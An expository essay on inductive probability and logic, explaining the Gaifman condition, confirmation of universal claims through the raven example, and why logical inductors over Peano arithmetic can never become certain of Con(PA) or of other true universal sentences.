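No logical inductor over PA becomes certain of Con(PA) in the limit, even though PA proves every instance of that sentence. Philosophers usually illustrate a similar problem about evidence for universal claims with ravens. A reasoner who sees one black raven after another should become more and more confident that all ravens are black. This happens only if the reasoner's prior, the probabilities it starts with, gives the claim a positive probability and satisfies the Gaifman condition.

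### Universal claims that start at zero

Suppose there are infinitely many ravens and we number them. The simplest prior treats the colour of each raven as a separate toss of a fair coin. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Ng and colleagues, 2012) shows that this prior doesn't learn from observations. After a thousand black ravens, the next one still has only a 50% chance of being black. The next m ravens are all black with probability 2^−m, so the probability that every raven is black is 0, and it remains 0 whatever we observe.

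Laplace's rule of succession does better. It assumes that some unknown proportion θ of ravens is black and starts with every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability that the first n ravens are all black is then the average of θ^n, which is 1/(n + 1). After n black ravens, the probability that the next k are black too is

(n + 1)/(n + k + 1).

With n = 1,000, this gives 99.9% for the next raven, 99% for the next ten, 0.1% for the next million, and 0 for all the remaining ravens. A reasoner who follows Laplace's rule therefore confidently expects the next raven to be black but is certain that a non-black raven exists.

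Rathmanner and Hutter consider several ways to avoid this problem. Patrick Maher suggested assuming there are finitely many ravens. They reply that if there are a million ravens, seeing a thousand black ones raises the probability that all are black from about one in a million to only about one in a thousand. We could also settle for a weaker claim, such as "at least 99% of ravens are black", which Laplace's rule makes 99.996% probable after a thousand black ravens. But we would still have to decide how to treat the original claim. Giving it probability 0 means being certain that every rule has exceptions, and the only alternative they see is to drop such claims from the language.

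A better remedy is to give the claim a positive probability at the start. Suppose we put half of the prior on "all ravens are black" and spread the other half evenly over θ, as Laplace did. After n black ravens, the claim has probability (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 99% after a hundred. If a non-black raven turns up, the claim's probability drops to 0 and we return to Laplace's rule. This prior favours one proportion, and we might also want to confirm that exactly half of all ravens are black, or a fraction 1/π of them. We can't give every proportion a positive probability, because there are uncountably many. Rathmanner and Hutter propose Solomonoff's prior, which gives a positive probability to every computable proportion.

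### A positive prior is not enough

Suppose a prior gives "all ravens are black" a probability of 0.2. The claim implies that the first n ravens are black, so once we have seen that they are, its probability is 0.2 divided by the prior probability that the first n are black. This prior probability falls as n grows, but never below 0.2. If it approaches 0.2, our belief in the claim approaches certainty. But if it approaches 0.5, our belief approaches only 40%. The remaining 0.3 is the prior probability that every numbered raven is black but some unnumbered raven is not, which we can't rule out by observing numbered ravens.

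The Gaifman condition excludes this second case. It requires, for every formula ψ, that as n grows

P(for every x, ψ(x)) = lim P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)),

P(for some x, ψ(x)) = lim P(ψ(0) or ψ(1) or … or ψ(n)).

Either equation implies the other, because "for some x, ψ(x)" is the negation of "for every x, not ψ(x)". If the universal claim has a prior probability p above 0, then its probability given the first instances is

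p / P(ψ(0) and ψ(1) and … and ψ(n)),

which approaches p/p = 1.

Laplace's prior satisfies the condition, since 1/(n + 1) approaches 0, the probability it gives to "all ravens are black". Its only fault is that this probability is 0. The limit of a logical inductor over PA gives Con(PA) a positive probability but fails the condition. It is already certain of every instance, so learning them doesn't change its belief in Con(PA), which stays below 1.

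### Fixing the domain

In 1964, Gaifman stated the condition for sentences about a set of objects that all have names. Dana Scott and Peter Krauss named it after him in 1966 and extended the theory to a logic whose sentences can combine infinitely many others. In 1982, Gaifman and Snir made the condition an axiom of their framework, where arithmetic is fixed and only empirical predicates vary.

With this axiom, the probabilities of the simplest empirical sentences determine all the others. For example, "heads comes up infinitely often" means that for every x, some toss after x lands heads. If the coin is fair, the chance of at least one head in the m tosses after x is 1 − 2^−m, which approaches 1 as m grows. The equation for "for some" then gives probability 1 to a head somewhere after x. Any finite number of sentences that each have probability 1 are jointly true with probability 1, so the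 equation for "for every" gives the whole sentence probability 1.

Gaifman and Snir also proved that a reasoner who learns the result of each toss in turn will, with probability 1, approach certainty in every true sentence of the language and probability 0 for every false one. Two reasoners whose priors give probability 0 to the same sets of possible worlds will, with probability 1, come to agree. But "with probability 1" here means according to the reasoner's own prior. Laplace's prior gives probability 0 to the world where all ravens are black, so the theorem is consistent with a reasoner in that world remaining certain forever that a non-black raven exists.

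Mercier and colleagues argue that the Gaifman condition follows from the choice of domain, with no extra assumption, if every model has the same domain and every object in it has a name. In such models, "for some x, ψ(x)" is true exactly when at least one of the instances ψ(0), ψ(1), and so on is true. The set of models where the existential sentence holds is therefore the union of the sets where each instance holds. By countable additivity, the weight of this union is the limit, as n grows, of the weight of the models where at least one of the first n instances holds, which is the Gaifman condition.

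The proof has a gap, because countable additivity isn't automatic here. For completions of a theory, it follows from compactness, but compactness fails when the domain is fixed. Any finite number of the sentences "raven 0 is black", "raven 1 is black" and so on are compatible with "some raven is not black", but all of them together are not. Mercier and colleagues take countable additivity from a result of Gaifman and Snir, which covers only probabilities that already satisfy the Gaifman condition.

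The proposition is correct only if we assume countable additivity as well as a fixed domain, as a counterexample shows. For each n, there is a world n where exactly the first n ravens are black. We classify every set of numbers as large or small, so that finite sets are small, exactly one of each set and its complement is large, and the overlap of two large sets is large. (This classification is called a nonprincipal ultrafilter.) We then give a sentence probability 1 if the set of worlds where it is true is large, and 0 otherwise. These probabilities add up correctly for any finite number of sentences. "Raven 7 is black" is true in all but finitely many worlds, so it gets probability 1, as does the same sentence about any other raven. But "all ravens are black" is false in every world, so it gets probability 0.

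### Which priors can confirm universal claims?

Hutter and colleagues work in higher-order logic, which can quantify over functions and predicates as well as objects, and they don't fix the domain in advance. They define a class of models called separating. In a separating model, if two different functions have names in the language, they differ on some input that also has a name. For example, compare "black" with a predicate that is true of everything. If some object is not black, these two predicates differ, so some named object is not black. Every false universal claim in a separating model therefore has a named counterexample.

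The standard model of arithmetic has this property for claims about numbers because every number has a numeral, but a model of PA where Con(PA) fails lacks it because the counterexample has no numeral. Hutter and colleagues prove that a prior satisfies the Gaifman condition exactly when the non-separating models have total probability 0.

The Gaifman condition depends on which names the language contains. In one example, a model contains the ordinary numbers and some extra elements, and a predicate B is true of everything except one extra element. The model is non-separating because the exception has no name. But if we add an operator meaning "the x such that", we can name the exception "the x such that B is false of x". A prior can then satisfy the Gaifman condition and still give this model positive probability, so seeing that B is true of 0, 1, 2 and so on need not lead to certainty that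 B is true of everything.

The other requirement is that the prior give positive probability to every sentence that has a separating model. Hutter and colleagues call such a prior Cournot, after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held that an event singled out in advance will not happen if its probability is 0. Non-dogmatism is stronger, because it also requires positive probability for sentences that have only non-separating models.

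Non-dogmatism can conflict with the Gaifman condition. Suppose the language has only one name, a, and consider the sentence "a is black, but something is not black". This sentence is consistent, so a non-dogmatic prior gives it positive probability. But "a is black" is the only instance of "everything is black" that the language can express. The Gaifman condition therefore gives "everything is black" the same probability as "a is black", so the original sentence gets probability 0.

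Hutter and colleagues' main theorem on confirmation is that a prior can confirm every universal claim that has a separating model exactly when the prior is both Gaifman and Cournot. A prior confirms a claim if the claim's probability approaches 1 as we condition on more and more of its instances, in an order that eventually includes every name.

The calculation with p/p shows that the two requirements are enough. To see that the prior must be Cournot, we can write any sentence φ as the universal claim "for every x, φ and x = x". The prior can confirm this claim only if it gives φ positive probability.

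Confirmation of a claim also requires the Gaifman equation to hold for it, so the equation holds for every claim that has a separating model. The remaining case is a claim "for every x, ψ(x)" that has no separating model. Then ψ(t) is false for some name t in some separating model. Let χ be the sentence "not ψ(t)". The claim "for every x, ψ(x) or χ" has a separating model, so the equation holds for it. χ is incompatible with the original claim and with any conjunction of its instances that includes ψ(t). We can therefore subtract the probability of χ from both sides, which leaves the equation for the original claim.

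Such priors exist for any language with countably many symbols. Hutter and colleagues list all the sentences that have a separating model, choose one such model for each, and give the ith model a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), so the weights add up to 1. The prior is Gaifman because all the weight is on separating models, and it is Cournot because every sentence on the list has positive probability. If "all ravens are black" is the thousandth sentence on the list, its prior probability is at least 1 in 1,001,000.

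The theorem doesn't bound the number of black ravens needed to make this claim probable, because that number depends on the other models chosen. A program also can't carry out the construction, since no program can decide which sentences have separating models. For arithmetic, no computable sequence of guesses even converges to such a prior.

### Checkable instances and the full condition

The Gaifman condition applies to every quantified sentence, but we can also require it only for universal sentences whose instances a program can check. If such a sentence is true, PA proves all its instances, so any coherent distribution over PA gives every conjunction of them probability 1. The weaker condition therefore requires every true sentence of this kind, including Con(PA), to have probability 1. A reasoner about arithmetic is Gaifman inductive in the limit if its limiting probabilities meet this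 weaker condition.

The full condition requires much more. Consider the claim that a certain program stops on every input, meaning that for every x there is some y such that the program stops on input x within y steps. We can verify a true instance by running the program until it stops. But if the program runs forever on input 7, no finite run will show this.

If the claim is false for this reason, the weaker requirement gives it probability 0, because "The program never stops on input 7" is a true universal sentence with checkable instances and so gets probability 1. If the claim is true, the weaker requirement can leave its probability below 1, but the full condition gives it probability 1 because PA proves each instance.

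Mercier and colleagues repeat this argument for sentences with more and more alternations of "for every" and "for some". They conclude that a coherent distribution over PA that satisfies the full condition must give probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one, so there is exactly one such distribution. Many distributions satisfy the weaker requirement, because the true universal sentences leave other sentences undecided. Once we add empirical predicates, many distributions satisfy the full condition too, such as those for coins with different biases.

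### Why want the property?

Hutter and colleagues imagine an agent that numbers its observations from the moment it is switched on. It can express "all ravens are black" as the claim that, for every k, if observation k is a raven, it is black. Observations of other things also count as instances of the claim. If the agent never sees an exception, its belief in the claim should approach certainty, which they regard as a basic test of an inductive system. Gaifman inductivity doesn't require certainty after any finite number of observations, so it is compatible with the point made by the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus that the next case might always be an exception.

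Mercier and colleagues drop the condition but also present a case for it. An empiricist may hold that nothing is left to be uncertain about once we have made every observation in an infinite sequence. Someone with more practical aims may accept that we will never observe some things, but want inductive logic only for reasoning about the things we will observe. Statisticians also define the long-run behaviour of their methods in terms of sequences of observations, so it is natural to interpret universal claims the same way.

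I find these reasons persuasive for ravens, because an exception that could never be observed makes no difference to any prediction. They also seem to support ignoring the extra elements of nonstandard models, since no calculation on numerals reaches one. A reasoner that ignored these elements would be certain of Con(PA) in the limit, but it would have to assume that every number has a numeral, which the axioms of PA don't guarantee.

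## Why can a logical inductor not be Gaifman inductive?

A logical inductor over PA is not Gaifman inductive because it is non-dogmatic, meaning that its limit gives probability 1 only to sentences that PA proves. PA proves every instance of Con(PA), so the limit gives probability 1 to the conjunction of the first n instances for every n. The Gaifman condition would make the probability of Con(PA) the limit of these probabilities as n grows, which is 1. But PA does not prove Con(PA), so the inductor's limit gives it a probability below 1.

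In this example, the reasoner becomes certain of every instance through proofs alone, so it has nothing to observe. The failure also occurs when the reasoner must learn the instances by observation, as with ravens.

### Instances that the theory cannot prove

We add a new predicate R to the language of PA, with no axioms about it, and read R(n) as "raven n is black". Let a be the limiting probability of "everything is R", and let b_n be the limiting probability that R(0) to R(n) all hold but not everything is R. The probability that everything is R, given R(0) to R(n), is then

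a / (a + b_n).

As n grows, b_n never increases. If it approached 0, the reasoner's belief would approach certainty, as Gaifman inductivity requires. But a program can list the sentences "R(0) to R(n) all hold, but not everything is R" for n = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Any finite number of them can be true together, since R might fail only at some larger number, so by compactness the whole list is consistent with PA. Uniform non-dogmatism then gives an ε > 0 that b_n never falls below. So b_n approaches some number b above 0, and the reasoner's belief approaches a/(a + b).

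Suppose a is 0.20 and b is 0.05. The reasoner gives "everything is R" a probability of 1/3 when b_n has fallen to 0.40, and 2/3 when b_n reaches 0.10. The probability keeps rising as more instances come in, but it never exceeds 4/5.

The number b is the total weight of the completions that contain every instance R(0), R(1), R(2) and so on, but also contain "not everything is R". These completions hold only in nonstandard models, because in the ordinary natural numbers any exception to R would have a numeral. For example, we can take a nonstandard model of PA, choose a nonstandard element c, and let R be true of everything except c. This works even if we extend PA's induction axioms to formulas that mention R, because R(x) is equivalent to "x is not c" in this model, and PA's induction axioms already cover formulas that refer to a fixed element.

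The ceiling depends on the logical inductor and need not be 80%. We can build a logical inductor whose limiting probabilities for finitely many sentences are as close as we like to values we choose. This lets us raise the ceiling, though never to 100%. For example, if we choose 0.2 for "everything is R" and 0.0002 for "R(0) holds but not everything is R", then b is at most about 0.0002 and the ceiling is about 99.9% or higher.

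The limiting probability of "everything is R" is below 1 even if the deductive process releases R(0), R(1), R(2) and so on as theorems. The logical inductor then works over a larger theory, which has all these instances as axioms. This theory still has models where something is not R, so it doesn't prove "everything is R", and a logical inductor's limiting probability is below 1 for any sentence its theory doesn't prove.

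### Dropping non-dogmatism does not help

Both arguments rely on non-dogmatism, but Garrabrant and colleagues show that no computable procedure with a coherent limit can be Gaifman inductive, even if it is more dogmatic.

A program can easily be right about every universal sentence in the limit if its probabilities don't have to be coherent. It can give each universal sentence probability 1 until it finds a counterexample and 0 from then on, and give every other sentence probability ½. These probabilities are incoherent because Con(PA) gets probability 1, but "PA is consistent or ZFC is inconsistent", which follows from Con(PA), gets only ½.

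Suppose, then, that a program computes a probability P_n(φ) for every sentence φ and day n, that these probabilities converge to a limit P(φ), and that the limit has three properties:

- If a universal sentence is true, its probability is 1.
- If PA proves that φ implies ψ, then P(φ) ≤ P(ψ).
- P(φ) + P(not φ) = 1.

The last two are only a small part of coherence, and non-dogmatism is not on the list. We can still derive a contradiction.

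A day m is settled for a sentence σ if P_n(σ) stays within 0.1 of P_m(σ) on every later day n. Gödel's coding allows a sentence to refer to itself, so we can choose σ so that PA proves it equivalent to "on the first day that is settled for σ, the probability of σ is below 0.5".

Since P_n(σ) converges, there is a first settled day. Say it is day 900, and let θ be the sentence "day 900 is settled". θ is universal, because a program can compute P_900(σ) and compare it with the probability of σ on any given later day. θ is also true, so P(θ) = 1. PA proves that no earlier day is settled, because each is followed by a day when the probability has moved by more than 0.1. PA also proves the value of P_900(σ). PA and θ together therefore decide σ.

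If P_900(σ) is 0.3, PA proves that θ implies σ, so P(σ) must be 1. But the probability stays within 0.1 of 0.3 from day 900 onwards, so P(σ) is at most 0.4. If P_900(σ) is 0.8, PA proves that θ implies "not σ", so P(σ) must be 0, but the same 0.1 bound means P(σ) is at least 0.7. Every other value of P_900(σ) leads to a contradiction in the same way, so no program can approach a limit with all three properties.

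A logical inductor over PA has the last two properties, so it must lack the first. The argument produces a true universal sentence θ whose limiting probability is at most 0.6. If P_900(σ) is below 0.5, then P(σ) is below 0.6, and P(θ) can't exceed P(σ). If P_900(σ) is 0.5 or more, then P(not σ) is at most 0.6, and P(θ) can't exceed P(not σ).

We can make the doubt much stronger by using a hundred sentences. Let the jth be equivalent to "on the first day after which none of these hundred probabilities moves by more than 0.001, the jth is the lowest", with ties going to the smaller number. At most one of the hundred is true, so their limiting probabilities add up to at most 1, and the lowest probability on that day is at most 0.011. The sentence with that lowest probability therefore has a limiting probability of at most 0.012. The true universal sentence "none of the probabilities moves by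 more than 0.001 after that day" implies this sentence, so its limiting probability is also at most 0.012. The logical inductor's probability for each instance of the universal sentence converges to 1, but its limiting probability that there is a counterexample is at least 0.988.

For fully coherent distributions, another proof uses the path argument that showed that no coherent distribution over PA is computable. With an oracle for the halting problem, we can compute a limit-computable distribution to any accuracy and follow a path on which every finite conjunction has positive probability. This path is a completion of PA. If the distribution gives every true universal sentence probability 1, the completion contains all of them. The completion then implies the correct output of every program that stops, even one that consults the halting oracle, because each oracle answer is either "this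 program stops", which PA proves when it is true, or "this program never stops", which is a universal sentence. But we can write a program that uses the oracle to compute what the completion implies about the program's own output, and then outputs something else, which is a contradiction.

We also can't make a logical inductor Gaifman inductive by adding the true universal sentences to its axioms, because no program can list them. If one could, we could solve the halting problem. To find out whether a program stops, we would run it and wait until either it stopped or the sentence "this program never stops" appeared on the list.

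### Probabilities that never settle

The contradiction about σ assumes that every probability converges, so a procedure might avoid it by letting some probabilities oscillate forever. For example, on day n, a program could accept each of the first n universal sentences that has no counterexample below n. It could then go through the first n other sentences, accepting each one unless it finds a proof of at most n characters that PA and the sentences accepted so far refute it. It gives accepted sentences probability 1 and the rest 0. For each true universal sentence, there is a day after which the program always accepts it.

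At a workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski found a different fault in procedures of this kind. It concerns Π2 sentences, such as "this program stops on every input". These have the form "for every x there is some y such that ψ(x, y)", where a program can check ψ for any two given numbers. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New report* (2014), a reasoner that converges to certainty about true universal sentences and has "some plausible coherence properties" must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short true Π2 sentences.

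The following three assumptions are enough for a proof:

- A program computes P_n(φ) for every sentence φ and day n.
- If θ is a true universal sentence, P_n(θ) approaches 1.
- If PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then any excess of P_n(φ) + P_n(ψ) over 1 shrinks to 0.

Let χ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to "for every k ≥ 1, there is a day after day k on which the probability of χ is below 1/k". Suppose χ is false. Then for some k, say 20, the probability of χ is at least 1/20 on every day after day 20. This bound is a true universal sentence, so by Gaifman inductivity its probability approaches 1. PA proves that the bound is incompatible with χ, so the probability of χ must approach 0, which contradicts the bound. So χ must be true, and its probability must fall below every positive level infinitely often.

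If the probability of χ converges, its limit is 0. PA can't refute χ, because χ is true, so a limit of 0 makes the reasoner dogmatic. Garrabrant and colleagues cite the theorem in this form and conclude that no program can approach beliefs that are both non-dogmatic and Gaifman inductive, even if those beliefs need only be weakly coherent.

If every probability must converge, the argument about σ gives a stronger conclusion, since it doesn't need non-dogmatism. The argument about χ also applies to procedures whose probabilities don't converge. It shows that such procedures can't become certain of universal sentences without at times giving a true Π2 sentence a probability near 0.

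### The full condition and Tarski's theorem

These arguments require certainty only about universal sentences whose instances can be checked. The full Gaifman condition also covers sentences with several alternating quantifiers. Mercier and colleagues prove that, over PA, the only coherent distribution satisfying the full condition assigns probability 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic.

We can prove this one quantifier at a time, after moving all the quantifiers to the front of each sentence. A finite calculation decides any sentence with no quantifiers, so PA proves the sentence if it is true and refutes it if it is false. Every coherent distribution therefore gives it probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Now suppose the distribution does the same for all sentences with four quantifiers, and take a sentence "for some x, ψ(x)" with five.

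If "for some x, ψ(x)" is true, then ψ(n) is true for some number n. Since ψ(n) has four quantifiers, it has probability 1, and so does "for some x, ψ(x)", which follows from it. If "for some x, ψ(x)" is false, every instance has probability 0, and so does every finite disjunction of instances. By the Gaifman condition, the probability of "for some x, ψ(x)" is the limit of the probabilities of these disjunctions, which is 0. A sentence that begins with "for every x" is equivalent to the negation of one that begins with "for some x" and has the same number of quantifiers, so the distribution is right about it too.

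The published statement of the theorem contains a misprint. For two mutually exclusive sentences φ and ψ, it sets the probability of "φ or ψ" to the product of their probabilities, but the proof needs the sum. No distribution could satisfy the printed rule. If φ is a theorem and ψ is its negation, the product is 1 × 0 = 0, but "φ or ψ" is also a theorem and must have probability 1.

The theorem matters for computability because Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. If some formula did, we could use Gödel's coding to write a sentence λ equivalent to "λ does not satisfy the formula", and λ would be true exactly when it was not true.

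But a formula can define the sentences to which a limit-computable distribution gives probability 1. These are the sentences φ such that, for every k, P_n(φ) stays above 1 − 1/k from some day on. If the distribution satisfied the full Gaifman condition, this formula would define truth, which is impossible. Adding empirical predicates such as R to the language doesn't help, because the distribution would still have to assign probabilities to every sentence of pure arithmetic.

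The full condition is therefore much harder to meet than certainty about true universal sentences, although no program can approximate a coherent distribution that achieves either. For universal sentences, one more oracle is enough. A machine that can decide the halting problem for programs with a halting oracle could follow the standard recipe for a completion, starting from PA and all the true universal sentences. The distribution that puts all its weight on this completion is coherent and certain of every true universal sentence. For the full condition, no finite number of oracles is enough, even if each decides the halting problem for programs with the previous one, because formulas of arithmetic can define everything that these machines compute.

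### Two meanings of "non-dogmatic"

Garrabrant and colleagues name Gaifman and Snir, and Hutter and colleagues, among those who have asked for non-dogmatism. But these earlier frameworks also include the Gaifman condition, which a non-dogmatic limit over PA must violate. This conflict arises because people use "non-dogmatism" for two different requirements.

For Garrabrant and colleagues, a sentence must get positive probability unless the theory refutes it. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a theory fails to refute a sentence exactly when the sentence holds in at least one model of the theory. Every model therefore counts as a possibility, including the nonstandard ones. The negation of Con(PA) holds in some nonstandard model of PA, so it must get positive probability, which directly contradicts Gaifman inductivity. Hutter and colleagues call priors that meet this positive-probability requirement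 "strongly Cournot" and give an example of one that is not Gaifman.

On the other reading, a sentence must get positive probability only if it holds in at least one model of a suitable kind. Gaifman and Snir (1982) use the worlds built on the ordinary natural numbers, and Hutter and colleagues use the separating models, where every false universal claim has a named counterexample. A reasoner may then give probability 0 to the negation of Con(PA) and to "R(0), R(1), R(2) and so on all hold, but not everything is R". In the raven example, b is then 0, and the reasoner's belief rises to a/(a + 0) = 1.

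So non-dogmatism in this narrower sense is compatible with the Gaifman condition. In pure arithmetic the requirement is weak. The only completion of PA that gives every false universal claim a named counterexample is the true one, so a distribution that assigns probability 1 to every arithmetical truth trivially satisfies it. The requirement is more restrictive for sentences about ravens or coins, because many different worlds contain the same numbers.

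But the narrower reading doesn't make such a distribution easier to compute. The arguments about σ and Tarski's theorem don't assume non-dogmatism in either sense, so they apply to every coherent distribution that is certain of the true universal sentences or satisfies the full condition. The choice of reading does determine whether a logical inductor's doubt about Con(PA) counts as a virtue or a mistake.

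### What each approach gives up

All four frameworks keep coherence, and they differ in what they sacrifice for it:

| Framework | Gaifman condition | Sentences that must get positive probability | Can a program approach the probabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutter and colleagues | Yes | Those with a separating model | Not over arithmetic |
| Gaifman and Snir | Yes | For a non-dogmatic prior, those true in some world with the ordinary numbers | At best for simple empirical sentences |
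| Garrabrant and colleagues | No | Those the theory doesn't refute | Yes |
| Mercier and colleagues | No | No requirement | Yes |

The lack of a computable approximation is a serious drawback for Hutter and colleagues, because they hope that autonomous reasoning agents will eventually use approximations to their theory. Garrabrant and colleagues consider it disqualifying, since they put computability first on their list of requirements. They note that this requirement excludes the prior of Hutter and colleagues.

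Gaifman and Snir knew that no formula of arithmetic could define their probabilities for all sentences, so they call a distribution definable if a formula defines its values for just the elementary empirical sentences. These combine statements such as "toss 13 lands heads" using "and", "or" and "not". This is a reasonable standard for a fair coin, where those values are easy to compute and determine all the others. Mercier and colleagues object that these sentences contain nothing from arithmetic except the numerals. Arithmetic was included so that richer hypotheses would have probabilities, but the definition guarantees nothing about those probabilities.

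One compromise covers more sentences by limiting how many times they can alternate between "for every" and "for some". For any fixed limit, a formula of arithmetic can define truth for the sentences within it, so a definable prior can cover them. Mercier and colleagues mention but reject this option. Computable priors of this kind would cover only sentences whose quantifiers all have a bound, such as "for every x below 1,000", and general laws have no such bound.

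Mercier and colleagues instead drop the Gaifman condition, as Garrabrant and colleagues do. They are less satisfied with the result, because they don't think limit-computable probabilities are good enough. They therefore suggest weakening coherence itself. For example, a reasoner might have to be certain of B only after it has learned both A and "A implies B".

The argument about σ gives some idea of how much coherence a reasoner would have to give up to be certain of every true universal sentence. Suppose that a computable reasoner's probabilities converge, that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1, that it eventually becomes certain of each theorem of PA, and that it infers B whenever it is certain of A and of "A implies B". If it also became certain of every true universal sentence, it would become certain of θ and of the theorem connecting θ to σ, and so of σ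 or its negation, which leads to the same contradiction as before. A computable reasoner with converging probabilities that is certain of all true universal sentences must therefore remain unsure of some theorem of PA forever, fail to draw that inference, or give some sentence and its negation probabilities that don't add up to 1.

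## What does a logical inductor learn from instances instead?

A logical inductor over PA never becomes certain of a universal sentence that PA can't prove, but it learns to expect the instances, often long before anyone could check them. Garrabrant and colleagues call this provability induction. Suppose a program writes out a sequence of theorems φ1, φ2, φ3, ..., producing the nth in time polynomial in n. Then, however long the proofs are, the probability the inductor assigns to φn on day n approaches 1 as n grows. If the sentences are all refutable instead, the probability approaches 0.

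### Expecting theorems before their proofs

Suppose the price of φn on day n is below 90 cents for infinitely many n. A trader can buy one share the first time this happens and hold it until the deductive process has proved the sentence. The share is then worth a dollar under every truth assignment consistent with what has been proved, so the trader has gained more than 10 cents. It then buys a share of the next φn priced below 90 cents on day n, and repeats the process. It never holds more than one unsettled share, so it never has more than 90 cents at risk, and after a thousand such trades it is over $100 ahead.

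This trader may miss most of its chances. If the proof of φn takes 2^n days to appear, then after buying a share on day 20 the trader waits more than a million days before buying another, and it ignores every cheap sentence in between. But there are infinitely many cheap sentences, so its gains grow without limit.

The trader also has to find out when a share is settled while still running in polynomial time. On day n it reruns the deductive process for a limited number of steps, and treats the share as unsettled if it doesn't reach the proof. Noticing a proof late delays the next purchase but loses no money. The trader uses a ramp so that its orders vary continuously with prices, and its unsettled fractions never add up to more than one share.

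The trader's program contains no explanation of why the sentences are true. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the list of sentences to the claims of Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof, and the inductor to his rigorous colleague G. H. Hardy. Once Hardy has verified enough claims, he starts to trust new ones that he is far from able to prove.

The theorem is not limited to checking the nth sentence on the nth day, because it also applies to lists that skip sentences. If a program can list the sentences quickly, another can quickly list every second one, or the 1st, 4th, 9th and so on. φ1,000,000 is the 1,000th sentence on that last list, so its price on day 1,000 belongs to a pattern that the inductor must learn to get right. By a companion theorem, the confidence also lasts. For any margin, such as 1 cent, the price of φn stays within that margin of a dollar from day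 n onwards for all but finitely many n.

Suppose the deductive process releases "raven n is black" on day 2^n. By day 1,000, it has released these sentences only for ravens 0 to 9. The theorem still implies that the price of "raven n is black" on day n approaches a dollar as n grows.

### The instance and the general claim

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a very slow program, prg, that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input. The theory can't prove this in general, but it can prove each instance, since a proof can trace the program's run on that input. Writing down "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2" takes almost no time, even if running prg on n takes longer than the age of the universe. The price of the nth instance on day n therefore approaches 1, while the price of the general claim has a limit below 1 because the claim is unprovable.

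We can also combine many instances in one sentence. Let f be any computable function, and consider the sentence "prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input up to f(n)". This is also a theorem, because a finite calculation would verify it. It is quick to write because it contains the definition of f and the numeral for n, not the value of f(n). Its price on day n therefore approaches 1 as well.

Suppose the general claim has a limiting probability of 0.7. Exactly one of three things is true: prg never fails, it fails on some input up to f(n), or its first failure comes later. The prices of these three sentences on day n have a sum that approaches 1, which tells us where the remaining 0.3 goes:

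| Sentence | Price on day n approaches |
|---|---|
| prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2 | 1 |
| prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input up to f(n) | 1 |
| prg fails on some input up to f(n) | 0 |
| prg fails, but on no input up to f(n) | 0.3 |
| prg never fails | 0.7 |

The table is the same whether f(n) is 2n or a function that grows too fast to write with towers of exponents. The inductor still assigns a 30% probability to a failure existing, but it learns to expect that failure to lie beyond any computable bound.

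### Trusting a theory for any computable length

Con(PA) behaves like the claim about prg. For any computable f, the price on day n of "no proof of a contradiction from PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" approaches 1, while the limiting price of Con(PA) itself is below 1. So if f tries a new method of finding a contradiction on each input, the inductor learns to expect that it will fail. Garrabrant and colleagues add that if we ask instead about consistency in general, the inductor "will start waxing philosophical about non-standard numbers".

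The result extends to stronger theories. If ZFC is consistent, an inductor over PA learns to expect that ZFC has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols, although PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent. Similarly, if a program never stops, the price on day n of "this program stops within f(n) steps" approaches 0, even if PA can't prove that the program runs forever.

Garrabrant and colleagues concede that trust in finite consistency is unimpressive by itself, since a program that assumes every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction would have it too. But that program would also treat an inconsistent theory as consistent until it found the contradiction. For example, let the nth theory be PA with the extra axiom "prg(n) = 5". Every one of these theories is inconsistent, but the obvious way to show it is to run prg on n. A logical inductor's price on day n for "the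 nth theory is inconsistent" approaches 1 as n grows, because these sentences are theorems and a program can list them quickly.

A logical inductor can become confident in the instances of a law without being confident in the law. For example, an inductor over PA together with the negation of Con(PA) becomes certain in the limit that PA is inconsistent. Its theory also proves, by calculation, that PA has no proof of a contradiction with up to f(n) symbols, so the inductor learns to expect that too. It ends up certain that the law is false and confident of every instance. Garrabrant and colleagues say in their shorter 2017 paper that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is "not very transparent", but in this case it can't be reasoning from the law to its instances.

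### Learning frequencies

Many sequences contain both true and false sentences with no pattern that anyone can use. Garrabrant and colleagues take the digits of π at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could compute more than the first few of these digits. Let φn say that the nth of these digits is a 7. If the digits are as unpredictable as they look, the price of φn on day n approaches 10 cents as n grows. The price of each φn later moves to $0 or $1, when the deductive process settles the digit.

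"Logical Induction" defines "unpredictable" using rules for selecting sentences from the list. A rule gives each sentence a weight between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. The rule must run efficiently, and its weights may depend continuously on the market's prices. A sequence of sentences, each of which the theory proves or refutes, is pseudorandom with frequency p if the weighted fraction of true sentences approaches p for every such rule. If a program can list such a sequence quickly, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p.

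The proof uses a trader that buys φn whenever it costs less than, say, 9 cents, again with at most one unsettled share at a time. The trader's orders are themselves a permitted selection rule, so about a tenth of the shares it buys pay a dollar, and it gains about a cent or more per share on average. It can lose money for a while, but only a limited amount, because the fraction of shares that pay must eventually approach a tenth. Provability induction is the special case with p = 1, where every selection rule picks out only true sentences.

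The definition fails for some sequences that we would still call unpredictable. Suppose the sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each cluster has its own far-off digit of π, and all its sentences are true if that digit is even and false if it is odd. If the third cluster is true and the fourth is false, at least 90% of the first 111 sentences are true but at most 10% of the first 1,111. The fraction of true sentences may never converge, even though a good reasoner should give each sentence a probability of 50%.

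Garrabrant and colleagues cover this case by testing only patient selection rules. A patient rule limits the total weight on the sentences between day n and some later day, which is chosen to leave time for settling earlier sentences. This prevents a thousand copies of one coin toss from counting as a thousand separate pieces of evidence. If the fraction of true sentences approaches a half under every patient rule, the price on day n approaches 50 cents.

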